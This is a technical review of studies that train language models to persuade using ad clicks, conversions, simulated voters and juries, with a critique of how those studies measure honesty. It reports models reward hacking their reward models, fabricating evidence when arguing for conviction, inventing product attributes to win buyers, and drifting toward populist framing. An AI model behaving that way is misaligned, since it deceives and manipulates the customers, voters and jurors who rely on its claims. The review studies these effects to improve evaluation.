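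A company can also use a reward model without training the model that writes the text. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes a system that ranks a language model's marketing texts with a reward model, then chooses among the best by testing their open rates. Between rounds, the language model gets a prompt with the current leading text, critiques drawn from past results and a request to "push the creative further", but no instruction to keep to the facts. Best-of-k selection, which researchers have tried in political conversations, is simpler because it only involves generating several replies and sending the highest-scoring one. An evaluator who asks a company only whether it has trained its model on customers' choices would miss both methods.

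### AdLlama: training on clicks at Facebook

The largest published field test of such training comes from Meta. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The advertiser writes the original, reviews the suggestions, edits them if necessary, and can run up to five versions of the ad. Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

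The training data came from an older feature that let advertisers test several texts of their own for one ad. The image, title and targeting stayed the same, so a difference in click rate should come from the text. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that had been shown at least 2,000 times. They built about 7 million pairs from these, marking the text with the higher click rate in each pair as the winner.

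The resulting reward model picked the text with the higher click rate in about 57% of pairs it had not trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy is low partly because the data are noisy. With 2,000 views per text and a click rate around 3%, a text that is truly better by 0.2 percentage points would still record the lower click rate about 36% of the time. The older feature also gave more views to texts that were doing well, so two versions may not have reached the same kinds of people. A reward model this weak can still be useful because a small advantage adds up over many ads, but its prediction for any single pair is unreliable.

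Jiang and colleagues then trained the writing model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small. The objective was to maximise

E[ r(x, y) − β · KL(π_φ, π_ref) − α · length(y) ].

The first term is the reward model's score for the new ad text *y*, given the advertiser's original *x*.

The second is a penalty for drift, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model being trained, π_φ, from a fixed reference model, π_ref. The divergence is zero if the two models give every text the same probability, and about 2.3 if the trained model's texts are typically ten times as likely under it as under the reference. The penalty matters because the reward model learned only from ads that people wrote, and its scores become unreliable for text that looks very different.

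The third term counts the text's length in tokens (words or word fragments), because without it the model tended to write too much. The weights β and α set how much the score must rise to offset more drift or more length. No term measures whether a claim is true, so the objective penalizes a false claim only if the claim also changes one of the three terms.

Despite the penalties, after enough training the reward model's scores kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. This is called overoptimization, or reward hacking, and it happens when the language model exploits errors in the reward model instead of writing better ads. Jiang and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small round of human ratings to choose an earlier version of the language model. Those checks can catch text that people find odd, but they would probably miss a false claim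 that is fluent and plausible.

#### What the field test measured

The test ran for ten weeks, from 16 February to 25 April 2024, with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave 17,217 of them AdLlama and the other 17,632 an earlier model, trained to imitate well-written ads but not trained on clicks. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations.

Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate (p = 0.03), a rise from roughly 3.1% to 3.3% of views. The published standard error gives a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so it is fairly certain that the click rate rose, but not by how much. The gap was larger without adjustment for the advertisers' characteristics, with click rates of 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04% without it.

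These numbers measure the effect of offering advertisers the tool, which differs somewhat from the effect of the text it writes. They cover all the ads that the advertisers created to prompt an immediate response, including ones they wrote themselves. Advertisers with AdLlama also made 18.5% more variations, though not more ads, so some of the gain may come from the delivery system having more versions to choose from. The test compared AdLlama with another model, so it doesn't show how AdLlama's texts compare with ads written entirely by people.

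Jiang and colleagues measured clicks rather than purchases. They used the click rate as a proxy for the true goal, the rate at which views lead to purchases or other conversions, because they say conversions are too rare to give a clean signal. They also did not measure truthfulness, and their list of things to balance against performance includes creativity, tone and variety, but not accuracy. They note that the machine-written examples used for the earlier models had higher rates of hallucination (made-up content), but they give no such rate for AdLlama.

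The accuracy of the tool's suggestions is hard to check because its input is the advertiser's own text, with no product description to compare them against. The only safeguard described is that the advertiser has to select each version before it runs. Advertisers know their products, but they also profit from the clicks.

### What advertising platforms run in 2026

Meta has expanded these tools since the AdLlama test. In June 2026 it began rolling out more text generation and testing features (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*). *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026) describes a service to which advertisers supply only context and guidance. By October Meta was testing features that give advertisers insight into their ads (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Advertising Week*). The AdLlama result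 is for a 2024 tool in which advertisers picked from a list, so it can't be applied to a service that leaves them less to do.

Meta (2025) also credits a model called GEM with significant increases in conversions on Facebook and Instagram. GEM helps choose which ads each person sees but doesn't write them, so those gains aren't evidence about persuasive text.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, has published much more about how it trains its ad-writing models. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for predicted conversions per view, along with quality and variety. In live use, it raised conversions per view by 9.19% over Baidu's older production model. A version that only imitated successful ads had raised them by 5.25%.

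In the experiment most useful to an evaluator, they added the rewards one at a time. "Semantic quality" is a combined score for correctness, relevance and avoiding risky claims such as exaggeration.

| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversions per view | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| Plus predicted conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| Plus variety | 0.320% | 0.621 |
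| Plus semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.935 |
| Same rewards, some penalties aimed at single words | 0.203% | 0.939 |

Adding the conversion reward more than tripled predicted conversions, and semantic quality fell sharply. When Wang and colleagues later rewarded quality too, quality recovered, but predicted conversions fell to less than half their peak. The table shows that a conversion reward can lower quality when the objective includes no term for quality. It is unclear how much of the persuasive gain depended on bad claims, because the conversion figures are a model's predictions, and some of the peak may be overoptimization that would have vanished with real customers. The quality score also mixes false claims with irrelevant ones.

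A newer Baidu system has been live since late May 2026 and serves more than 140,000 advertisers. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACTOR*, describe a model that drafts an ad description, receives written criticism from two checking models, and revises. One checker asks whether the text contains knowledge relevant to the search. The other asks whether the advertiser's landing page, the page that the ad links to, supports every selling point. The reward is a weighted sum of the two verdicts and a predicted click rate:

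r = w_KC · r_KC + w_LP · r_LP + w_CTR · r_CTR,

where KC stands for knowledge, LP for consistency with the landing page and CTR for clicks. Each verdict is 0 or 1, and the weights appear to be 1, 2 and 5 in that order. Clicks have the largest weight, but predicted click rates are only around 12%. With those weights, an unsupported claim that fails the consistency check would have to raise the predicted click rate by 40 percentage points to pay for itself. An evaluator who looked at the weights alone would get the priorities backwards.

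The system's descriptions passed the consistency check 87.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for Baidu's previous model, which trained on the same rewards without the rounds of criticism. Advertising revenue rose by 0.74% (interval 0.13% to 1.40%). The pass rate may overstate how consistent the descriptions are, because the final test used the same checking instructions as the training, although a different model applied them.

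An example from Wei and colleagues shows how the checker can miss unsupported claims. The first draft of an ad for electric pianos promised free shipping, and the checker rejected it because the advertiser's page didn't mention free shipping. The revised ad dropped that claim but still announced a limited-time discount, which doesn't appear in the page text printed beside the ad either. Baidu also runs a separate filter on finished ads, which deletes 4.3% of the system's health ads and 2.7% of its financial ads each day.

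### Reinforcement learning in a persuasion game

Ad platforms train models on short texts and quick responses. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to argue for a position. They based their set-up on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory.

The economists Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced the theory in 2011. In it, a sender wants a receiver to act in a certain way and controls what the receiver finds out. The sender can't lie. It commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal, and the receiver knows the rule and updates its beliefs correctly.

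Even so, the sender can gain a lot by choosing how much to reveal. Suppose 30% of a shop's refurbished watches are excellent, and customers buy a watch only if it has at least a 50% chance of being excellent. With no information, nobody buys. If the shop reveals the quality of every watch, it sells 30% of them. Suppose it instead uses an inspection that passes every excellent watch and three in seven of the others. Then 60% of the watches pass, and exactly half of those are excellent. Customers who know all this buy every watch that passes, so the shop sells twice as many as it would under full disclosure, without making a false statement.

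The receiver's beliefs must still average to the true probability. Here the receiver gives 60% of watches a 50% chance of being excellent and the other 40% no chance, which averages to the original 30%. This condition, called Bayes plausibility, limits how far an honest sender can sway a rational receiver.

Cheng and You turned this into a training exercise about debatable claims. A small model, Llama-3.2-3B, played the sender and wrote a message in favour of a claim. A larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, played the receiver and chose one of seven positions from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", scored from 1 to 7. The sender's reward was

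r(ω, m, a) = v(a, ω) − v̂(μ₀),

where *m* is the message, *a* is the position that the receiver then takes and ω is the true state of the world. v(a, ω) is the value of that position to the sender, and v̂(μ₀) is the value it could expect from the receiver's prior beliefs, μ₀. In short, the model earned whatever its message added to the receiver's support.

They trained it on about 2,700 examples, once with PPO and once with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO has the model write several messages for the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Baidu's RELATE also uses GRPO.

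Over three rounds of conversation, the untrained model moved the receiver by 0.21 points on the seven-point scale, and both trained versions moved it by 0.38. A single message had almost no effect before or after training (−0.01 and 0.03). PPO also increased the three-round shift in receivers that weren't used in training, from 1.34 to 1.67 points for a Mistral model and from 0.80 to 0.86 for a Qwen model.

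These improvements are real but small. In the same three-round test, GPT-4o moved the Llama receiver by 0.62 points and DeepSeek-R1 moved it by 1.27, so using a stronger model achieved more than training a weak one. The choice of receiver mattered even more, since the untrained sender moved Mistral six times as far as it moved Llama. A persuasion score therefore means little unless the evaluator knows which receiver was used.

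All the receivers were language models, and nobody measured whether the trained model persuades people. Cheng and You recruited 45 people, but only to judge whether the receiver's changes of mind looked reasonable. These people found that, on the whole, they did.

The exercise also drops the part of the theory that keeps the sender honest. Cheng and You present strategic persuasion as influence without deception, but the sender in their game doesn't commit to a rule, and it is rewarded only for the receiver's final position. A made-up statistic earns as much as a sound argument if it moves the receiver equally far. So the experiment can't show that a model trained this way learns to persuade by selecting true information, as the theory describes, and an evaluator would have to check its messages for false claims separately.

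### What each signal rewards

**Clicks** are plentiful and arrive quickly, and clicking takes the reader almost no effort. Training on them rewards text that makes people want to see more, whether through a clear offer or a teasing half-sentence. People click before they see the landing page, so an ad counts as a success even if the page contradicts its claim and the reader leaves at once. Baidu updates its click model daily with new data, which keeps it current with changing tastes but can also feed the effects of its own ads back into the reward.

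**Purchases** are closer than clicks to what a seller wants, and buyers have a reason to check the claims more carefully when they are about to spend money. But purchases are much rarer. At a conversion rate of 0.2%, about the level predicted in RELATE, a company needs roughly 16 times as many views to detect a given percentage improvement as it does at AdLlama's click rate of 3.1%. This pushes companies towards training on clicks, or on a reward model's predictions of purchases, which add that model's errors. Purchase records also leave out later returns and complaints.

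**Stated preferences** let a developer compare two texts under equal conditions. El and Zou collected them from simulated customers and human participants. But stating a preference doesn't involve spending money, so a pleasant description can win even if nobody would pay for the product. The positions in Cheng and You's game are also stated preferences, and they reward agreement with a claim whether or not it is true.

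Jiang and colleagues suggest weighting future rewards by how likely advertisers are to select a text. This might filter out claims that an advertiser knows to be wrong, but it would also favour flattering descriptions of the advertiser's own business.

**Votes** are the hardest signal to obtain and to interpret. In El and Zou's simulation, the two candidates had the same biography, so the votes rewarded only wording. A campaign that trained on real results would have only one outcome for thousands of messages, and many other factors would affect that outcome. Its vote share would also rise if a message kept the other side's supporters at home, so even a perfect measure of votes would not show whether a message had won people over or discouraged them from voting.

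## Checking whether training made the messages less honest

An evaluator has to measure honesty separately from win rates. El and Zou used probes, which are fixed questions that a second model answers about one message at a time. The second model, OpenAI's gpt-4o, saw both the message and its source text. El and Zou probed the messages that each model wrote, before and after training, for the 1,024 test texts. They ran every probe three times and reported the average share of messages it flagged.

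### What each probe catches and misses

The wording of the sales probe comes from American consumer law. gpt-4o has to decide whether a pitch would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize conduct" likely to count as "an unfair or deceptive act or practice". Read literally, this tests for bad advice, such as a pitch that explains how to cheat on a warranty. A pitch that invents a silicone case may well be deceptive itself, but it doesn't recommend deceptive conduct.

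gpt-4o seems to read the question more loosely than that, because El and Zou's hand check mostly agreed with its verdicts. But the wording never mentions the product description. gpt-4o therefore has to guess what a regulator would object to, when it could simply have compared two texts. It may pass an invented detail that looks too minor to be illegal, so a flag rate of 2% doesn't mean that the other 98% of pitches stayed true to the description.

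The election probe that El and Zou call "disinformation" is much more mechanical. It flags "numbers, statistics, or any quantitative claims" that the prompt does not explicitly contain. One of their source texts is the biography of David Kustoff, a Tennessee candidate who, as a federal prosecutor, oversaw trials that sent a senator and 12 other defendants to prison. A message saying that 13 defendants went to prison would be correct, but gpt-4o should flag it because the biography doesn't contain that number. It should also flag any other true figure that isn't in the prompt. An invented endorsement from a police union would pass because it contains no number.

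Disinformation usually means deliberate falsehood, but this probe doesn't test whether a claim is deliberate or false. "Unsupported numbers" is a more accurate name for what it counts. El and Zou ask the same question about social media posts, and one of their examples shows the difference. A news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post said 80. The article doesn't support that figure, but it doesn't rule it out either.

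Another election probe flags "charged populist language", with "take back" and "the system is broken" among its examples. It flags this tone whether or not the candidate already had it. Kustoff's biography, for instance, includes a promise to challenge "the way things are done in Washington". Such biographies probably explain why gpt-4o flagged about a quarter of the campaign statements before any training.

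El and Zou treat populism as a sign of misalignment, though they accept that it can reflect genuine public feeling. They argue that it sets "us" against "them", erodes trust in institutions by calling them corrupt even without evidence, and often reduces complex problems to slogans or scapegoats. In their view, a model that adopts such language simply because it wins approval no longer serves truth, safety or democracy.

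The probe doesn't test for any of those harms, though. "The system is broken" may fairly describe a court with a ten-year backlog, and "fight for the people" doesn't scapegoat anyone. Candidates of all parties use these phrases, and a model that left them out of a populist candidate's statement would misrepresent that candidate. A regulator would also struggle to defend a test that penalizes one political style.

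El and Zou's case is stronger when the model, rather than the candidate, chose the tone. If a model makes a moderate candidate sound like an insurgent because simulated voters like insurgents, the statement misleads real voters about the candidate. To measure that, an evaluator would have to compare the tone of each statement with the tone of the biography it was based on. Until someone does, it makes sense to report populist language separately from honesty.

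### How far the hand check supports the probes

El and Zou checked 20 messages for each probe by hand, ten positive and ten negative. They agreed with gpt-4o on 18 of the 20 for each of four probes: misrepresentation, populism, unsupported numbers in elections, and unsupported numbers in social media. They agreed on only 16 for the fifth probe, which covers posts that encourage dangerous or illegal acts.

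The meaning of "positive" is unclear here. El and Zou write that they selected positive and negative messages and then annotated them, which suggests that gpt-4o's labels came first. If so, two of the ten flagged pitches were false alarms. But in their results table, they count the same two pitches as faults that the probe missed.

Ten negative pitches are too few to rule out a high error rate, whether "negative" means unflagged or honest. If they were unflagged pitches and none contained a fault, the true share of faulty pitches among all unflagged ones could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If they were honest pitches and gpt-4o flagged none of them, the false alarm rate could also be as high as 26%. A rate of about 2% would be enough to produce every flag that the untrained Llama received.

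El and Zou also give one result per probe, not separate results for messages written before and after training. Separate results would be useful because training changes a model's style. If gpt-4o judges livelier prose more harshly, a change in style will look like a change in honesty.

### How much the flagged share changed

gpt-4o flagged 2.28% of Llama's pitches for misrepresentation before training with text feedback (TFB) and 2.60% after, or about 3 more pitches in 1,024. El and Zou report this as a 14.0% rise, which is correct as a relative change but sounds much larger. In elections, rejection fine-tuning (RFT) raised the share of Qwen's statements with unsupported numbers from 5.70% to 6.97%, or about 13 more statements (a relative increase of 22.3%). The share with populist language rose from 26.69% to 30.01%, or about 34 more statements (a relative increase of 12.5%).

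These rates come from a sample of products and candidates, and the model would have written somewhat different messages on another try. For two independent sets of *n* messages with flagged shares p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin of error on the change is

1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ].

For Llama's misrepresentation after TFB, this gives a margin of 1.3 percentage points. The estimated rise is 0.3 points, so the interval runs from a fall of 1.0 points to a rise of 1.7. The table gives the same calculation for the other main results, all from training on film characters. Where the margins for the two methods differ slightly, the table shows the larger one.

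| Fault | Model | Before | After RFT | After TFB | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation, sales | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% | ±1.3 |
| Misrepresentation, sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | ±0.9 |
| Unsupported numbers, elections | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% | ±2.0 |
| Unsupported numbers, elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | ±2.1 |
| Populist language, elections | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% | ±3.7 |
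| Populist language, elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | ±3.9 |
| Unsupported numbers, social media | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% | ±2.2 |
| Unsupported numbers, social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | ±1.5 |

None of the changes in sales or elections is larger than its margin. The margins may be somewhat too wide, because the trained and untrained models wrote about the same products and candidates. If some products tend to be flagged whichever model writes about them, a product-by-product comparison would be more precise, but El and Zou's published tables contain only totals, so we can't make that comparison from them.

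El and Zou call their results robust and cite standard deviations as support. Those deviations measure only how much the count changed when gpt-4o judged the same messages again. They don't include the chance variation in which products were in the test and which drafts the model wrote, which is usually the larger source of error.

The 14% figure is also fragile, because the entire rise comes from one of the three runs. In that run, gpt-4o flagged 18 of Llama's pitches (1.76%) before TFB and 28 (2.73%) after. In each of the other two runs, it flagged 26 (2.54%) both before and after.

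Settling the matter would take a larger test. An evaluator would need about 36,000 pitches from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.28% to 2.60%. Writing and probing that many pitches is feasible, but the test would also need far more product descriptions than El and Zou used.

The clearest effect is in social media. After TFB, the share of Qwen's posts with unsupported numbers rose from 1.66% to 4.79% (from about 17 posts to 49). The interval for that rise is 1.6 to 4.7 points, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. RFT also produced a clear rise. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though it won more of its contests than before. That fall barely exceeds the margin of error, and one such result among 16 comparisons could easily be due to chance.

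TFB brought the two models' rates closer together, from more than 6 points apart to less than 1, possibly because both learned to predict comments from the same simulated readers and developed a similar tendency to use figures. If so, the effect of training depends on a model's initial rate, and a model with a fairly low rate has more room to get worse. Two models are too few to establish this, but their opposite results are a good reason for a company to test the particular model it plans to use.

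### Which gain belongs with which harm

El and Zou's abstract pairs each competitive gain with a rise in harmful content, but in sales and elections the paired figures come from different training runs. The 6.3% sales gain is from Llama trained with RFT, and the 14.0% rise in "deceptive marketing" is from Llama trained with TFB. The 4.9% gain in vote share is from Llama trained with TFB, and the 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populism are from Qwen trained with RFT. The abstract they published with ICML, a machine-learning conference, contains the same pairs.

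These are the gains and harms that belong together:

| Contest | Model and method | Excess win rate | Relative rise in flagged messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, RFT | +6.26 points | misrepresentation +5.7% |
| Sales | Llama, TFB | +5.93 points | misrepresentation +14.0% |
| Elections | Llama, TFB | +4.87 points | unsupported numbers +26.2%, populist language +8.5% |
| Elections | Qwen, RFT | +2.41 points | unsupported numbers +22.3%, populist language +12.5% |

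Mixing figures from different runs can also make the harm look smaller. For Llama's 4.9% vote gain, the correct figure for unsupported numbers is higher than the one in the abstract. The mixing matters more in sales, where the run with the larger gain had less than half the relative rise in misrepresentation that the abstract pairs with that gain. The social media figures in the abstract all come from one run, Qwen with TFB.

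The abstract also compares two different kinds of percentage. The 6.3% sales gain is in percentage points, while the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is a relative change in a small rate. A reader who sees them together will probably conclude that dishonesty grew twice as fast as sales, which the data don't support. In relative terms, a move from 50% to 56.3% is a rise of about 12.5%. In percentage points, the matched sales result is an increase of 6.26 in choices and 0.13 in misrepresentation.

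El and Zou also report a strong positive correlation between performance and misalignment in eight of ten cases. Each case is one model on one probe, so each correlation uses at most three points: the untrained model and its two trained versions. The untrained model scores zero on both measures by definition, so if both trained versions score above zero on both, the correlation will nearly always be positive. With Qwen in sales, misrepresentation rose by 57.1% after RFT (about 5 pitches) but the win rate hardly moved (+0.08 points), so the extra flags weren't a side effect of greater success.

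### Results with the second audience

El and Zou repeated the whole experiment with demographic profiles as the audience. Misrepresentation rose again in all four combinations of model and method. The largest rise was for Llama with TFB, from 2.44% to 3.58%, or about 12 more pitches, which is still within the margin of error of 1.5 points. Populist language also rose in all four. Llama's share went from 20.87% to 23.86% with RFT and 24.38% with TFB. Qwen's rose by roughly five points with either method, more than sampling error would easily explain.

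The other results were less consistent. In elections, the share of statements with unsupported numbers fell by 12.0% for Qwen with RFT, rose by 7.9% for Qwen with TFB, and rose by 2.0% for Llama with both methods, so the average change was zero. On social media, the share of posts with unsupported numbers again rose sharply for Qwen with TFB, from 2.70% to 4.79%, but fell slightly for Qwen with RFT. Posts encouraging dangerous or illegal acts, which had become a little more common with the film characters, became a little less common. El and Zou discuss this unevenness and conclude that populism and misrepresentation are the robust effects.

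The repeat experiment also provides a check on noise, which El and Zou don't use. An untrained model's instructions don't mention its audience, so its flagged rates should have been the same in both experiments. But the untrained Llama used populist language in 23.02% of statements in one experiment and 20.87% in the other. That difference of 2.15 percentage points is larger than either rise that training produced in Llama with the film characters.

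Combining the experiments gives a better estimate than any single run. The four rises for each fault don't count as four separate confirmations, because RFT and TFB share the same untrained baseline, and one unusually low baseline makes both look worse. Averaging the two methods first, and then averaging across both models and both audiences, gives these changes:

- populist language rose by a little over 3 points, with a margin of about 1.6;
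- unsupported numbers in elections rose by 0.7 points, with a margin of about 0.9;
- misrepresentation in sales rose by 0.4 points, with a margin of about 0.5.

These margins ignore differences between one training run and the next, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater. On this evidence, training on simulated voters made campaign statements more populist. Training on simulated customers may have made pitches slightly less honest, but the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

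### From credentials to an enemy

El and Zou print fragments of three campaign statements for the same candidate. Before training, the model described the candidate as a father of three, a tireless advocate and a "powerful defender of our Constitution". In the statements it wrote after either kind of training, the candidate instead promised to stand against "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

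The subject has changed from the candidate's merits to a threat and the people responsible for it. El and Zou are right to call this new strategy more populist, but it is less clear that the message is less faithful. They trained the two models separately, yet both used the same eight-word phrase. The phrase most likely comes from the candidate's biography, which El and Zou don't print. If so, the models invented nothing, and training only taught them which line to emphasize.

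All three versions would therefore pass a check for unsupported claims. The trained statements could still be manipulative, but that depends on how voters react to them, so no judge, including gpt-4o, can determine it just by reading the statements.

### Measuring manipulation in people

Akbulut and colleagues measured both the tactics and their effect on people. Their evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro involved 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, in nine studies covering public policy, investment and health supplements. Each person marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100, then either chatted with the model for at least five exchanges or read a set of static cards, and marked their view again. The cards were also one-sided, so the studies compared two attempts at persuasion.

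The researchers counted how many people who started out neutral or in favor of the model's position moved further toward it, and how many who started out against it crossed the midpoint. They also looked at what people would do next, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus for a cause or a trial of a supplement. These tasks were staged, but the participants didn't know that until afterwards.

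The researchers used a language model as the judge to count manipulative tactics, much as El and Zou did, but tested it more thoroughly by comparing its labels with 5,401 human annotations on 499 replies from the model under study. Those replies came from policy conversations, so the researchers counted tactics only in the policy studies. An evaluator who reuses someone else's probe on a new kind of message should be equally careful.

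People were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model vilified a group, which the researchers call othering and maligning, and less likely to in those where it appealed to fear or guilt. The phrase "the radical progressive left" would probably count as othering and maligning, so the result fits the idea that simulated voters rewarded a tactic that also works on people. But this is only a correlation, one of many that the researchers tested without adjusting for the number of tests. The model may also have appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting it.

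Results for one topic didn't hold for another. On investments, the model changed people's views more often than the cards did, even when it wasn't instructed to manipulate. On health supplements, the model without that instruction was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing preference. Participants in India also responded differently from those in Britain and the United States on most measures. None of the studies tested a one-paragraph product pitch in an online shop, so a seller can't rely on these figures for one.

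When the researchers replaced the human participants with simulated ones, the model used manipulative tactics more often. An evaluator who relies on simulated conversations may therefore overestimate how manipulative a model will be with real customers.

The main gap in this approach is that it doesn't record whether people ended up believing something false, only how far they moved. Honest and manipulative arguments count towards the same total. For a more direct test of sales pitches, an evaluator could show each person one pitch, from the model before or after training, and then ask what the watch case is made of or how long the battery lasts. If readers of the trained model's pitches gave more wrong answers, that would be direct evidence of deception.

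### Checking claims against the evidence

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides a better method for checking the messages themselves than El and Zou's probes. It studied how language models describe products when they compete for buyers. The products were twenty real data-collection software tools, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram. Models acting as sellers rewrote the tools' descriptions before each of 19 rounds, and other models chose which tool to use. Each seller saw a real sample of its tool's output, and its only instruction was to get chosen more often.

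The judge in this study marked which of twelve named items, such as price or bestseller rank, a description claimed that the tool would return. To measure honesty, Tang and colleagues compared those claims with the sample output the seller had seen and counted a claim as unsupported if the item was missing from it. To measure accuracy, they used results from running every tool on thirty products or accounts and counted a claim as an overclaim if the tool returned the item for fewer than half of them.

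This design avoids most of the problems with El and Zou's sales probe. The judge only has to identify what the description claims, and a fixed comparison then checks those claims. A second judge from a different company agreed with 97% of the decisions for Amazon and 99% for Instagram. Keeping two records also distinguishes an honest mistake from a claim the seller had no basis for.

An evaluator could do the same with watch cases by listing a dozen attributes, such as material, colour, weight and water resistance, and marking which ones each pitch claims. They could then check the claims against the source text to find unsupported ones, and check those against the manufacturer's specification to find which are false. A correct guess of "silicone" would count as unsupported but not false. The method would still miss vague praise, which Tang and colleagues deliberately left out, and true statements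 that mislead by omission.

Their results also depended heavily on the model. The vendors' original Amazon descriptions averaged about 0.5 unsupported claims each. In the final round, descriptions by four of the five seller models averaged at most 0.8, while those by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 4.7. Nobody had trained these models on buyers' choices for the study. Differences between off-the-shelf models can therefore be far larger than any effect of El and Zou's training, so comparing a trained model with another company's untrained one reveals very little about the effect of training.

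Adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tool returns reduced Gemini's exaggeration to a mild level, but this won't work everywhere. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studied simulated merchants that invented product attributes under competitive pressure, and found that asking them to be honest did not reliably stop them. El and Zou's models had a similar instruction throughout.

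### Other experiments that trained models to persuade

The study closest to a replication is *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research and Princeton. It trained two Qwen3 models, including the 8-billion-parameter model that El and Zou had used, to argue for a conviction in criminal cases heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. The model argued as prosecutor for three turns, and a larger Qwen model played the juror and rated how likely it was to convict.

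The reinforcement learning reward was the change in the juror's belief, plus a small bonus for using the right format. As in El and Zou's experiments, it had no term for truth. But the measure of honesty was much closer to the one in *Toolflation*. A judge model compared the prosecutor's claims with the list of evidence and counted those with no basis in it, whether or not they contained a number.

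When the juror started with a 10% chance of convicting, the models fabricated about one claim per case before training and more than six after 100 training steps. Over the same period, the average shift in the juror's belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, grew from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The models also misrepresented real evidence more often and pressured the juror more, for example by urging it to update its belief.

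The smaller model fabricated more when it trained against a juror who was harder to persuade. At the end of training, 73% of its cases contained a fabrication if the juror was neutral, compared with nearly all of them if the juror was stubborn. The models also fabricated more on tasks outside the training, in which they played a seller arranging a house viewing or a nutritionist advising a patient. The larger model's fabrications more than doubled on these tasks. A company that trains a model on one product range should therefore test it on others, and on any different job it plans to give the model.

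It is hard to say why this effect is so much bigger than El and Zou's. Reinforcement learning can change a model much more than El and Zou's single round of RFT. Three turns of argument with a doubtful listener also give a model more opportunities to make things up than one paragraph about a watch case. Wei and colleagues also used a better measure, and El and Zou's probes may have missed most of the unsupported claims. Running a claim-by-claim check on El and Zou's pitches would show how much of the difference comes from measurement. In the Old Bailey experiment, the same Qwen model played the juror and counted the fabrications, so a second evaluator would make the count more convincing.

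Wei and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify their own fabrications as false. They asked the prosecutor model whether each of a set of fabricated claims from the arguments was an accurate fact about the case. As training went on, the models labeled more of the same fabrications as accurate, and they made more of these errors when asked in the middle of the argument. Some of the fabrication therefore looks like error rather than deliberate lying. That distinction matters only for definitions of deception that require intent, because a juror who believes the invented evidence is misled either way.

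Not every experiment has found more deception after training. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), the base model deceived in 51% of cases when it had an incentive to do so (interval 44% to 58%). Training with rewards that favoured the business raised this by at most 8 percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase because the intervals were so wide, and the training was fairly small in scale.

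The deception did work more often after training, which a count of false claims would not have shown. In a control condition, its success rate rose from 41% to 77% after fine-tuning on dialogues graded for deception, and to 76% when the grading was meant to favour honesty. The dialogues themselves therefore seem to have made the model better at deceiving, whether the reward favoured deception or honesty.

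## Why audience choice can reward false claims

A shopper looking at a watch online can't feel its case. Without the product description, the shopper can't tell an invented claim that the case is silicone from a true one, and votes based on how the claim sounds, so both claims win the same votes.

Training on those votes favours specific, attractive claims, whether or not they are true, and many products have only a few true ones. A model with a full specification can fill a paragraph with real selling points, but one writing about the refurbished Samsung watch has few facts to use and has to guess. If this account is right, unsupported claims should increase most for products whose descriptions contain few facts. An evaluator can check this by sorting the test products by the number of facts in their descriptions.

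The general problem is that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. Sales are a fair measure of a pitch's quality when nobody is selecting pitches by sales, because clear and relevant pitches tend to sell. But strong selection for sales also favors anything else that sells, including claims that shoppers would reject if they could check them.

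### How fast selection spreads a claim

Suppose that 2% of a model's drafts contain an unsupported claim, and that such a draft beats a draft without one 60% of the time. The developer trains on the winning draft from each pair, as El and Zou did. In 0.04% of pairs, both drafts contain an unsupported claim, so the winner does too. In another 3.92%, only one draft does, and that draft wins 60% of the time. Altogether, 2.39% of the winners contain an unsupported claim. Among 1,024 products, that is about 24 training examples with an unsupported claim, compared with about 20 if the developer had picked drafts at random.

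A model that matched its training examples perfectly would now make such claims 2.39% of the time, and the next round would start from that rate. After five rounds the rate would be about 4.9%, more than double the original. Each round raises it by at most a fifth, an increase too small to detect in a test on 1,024 products.

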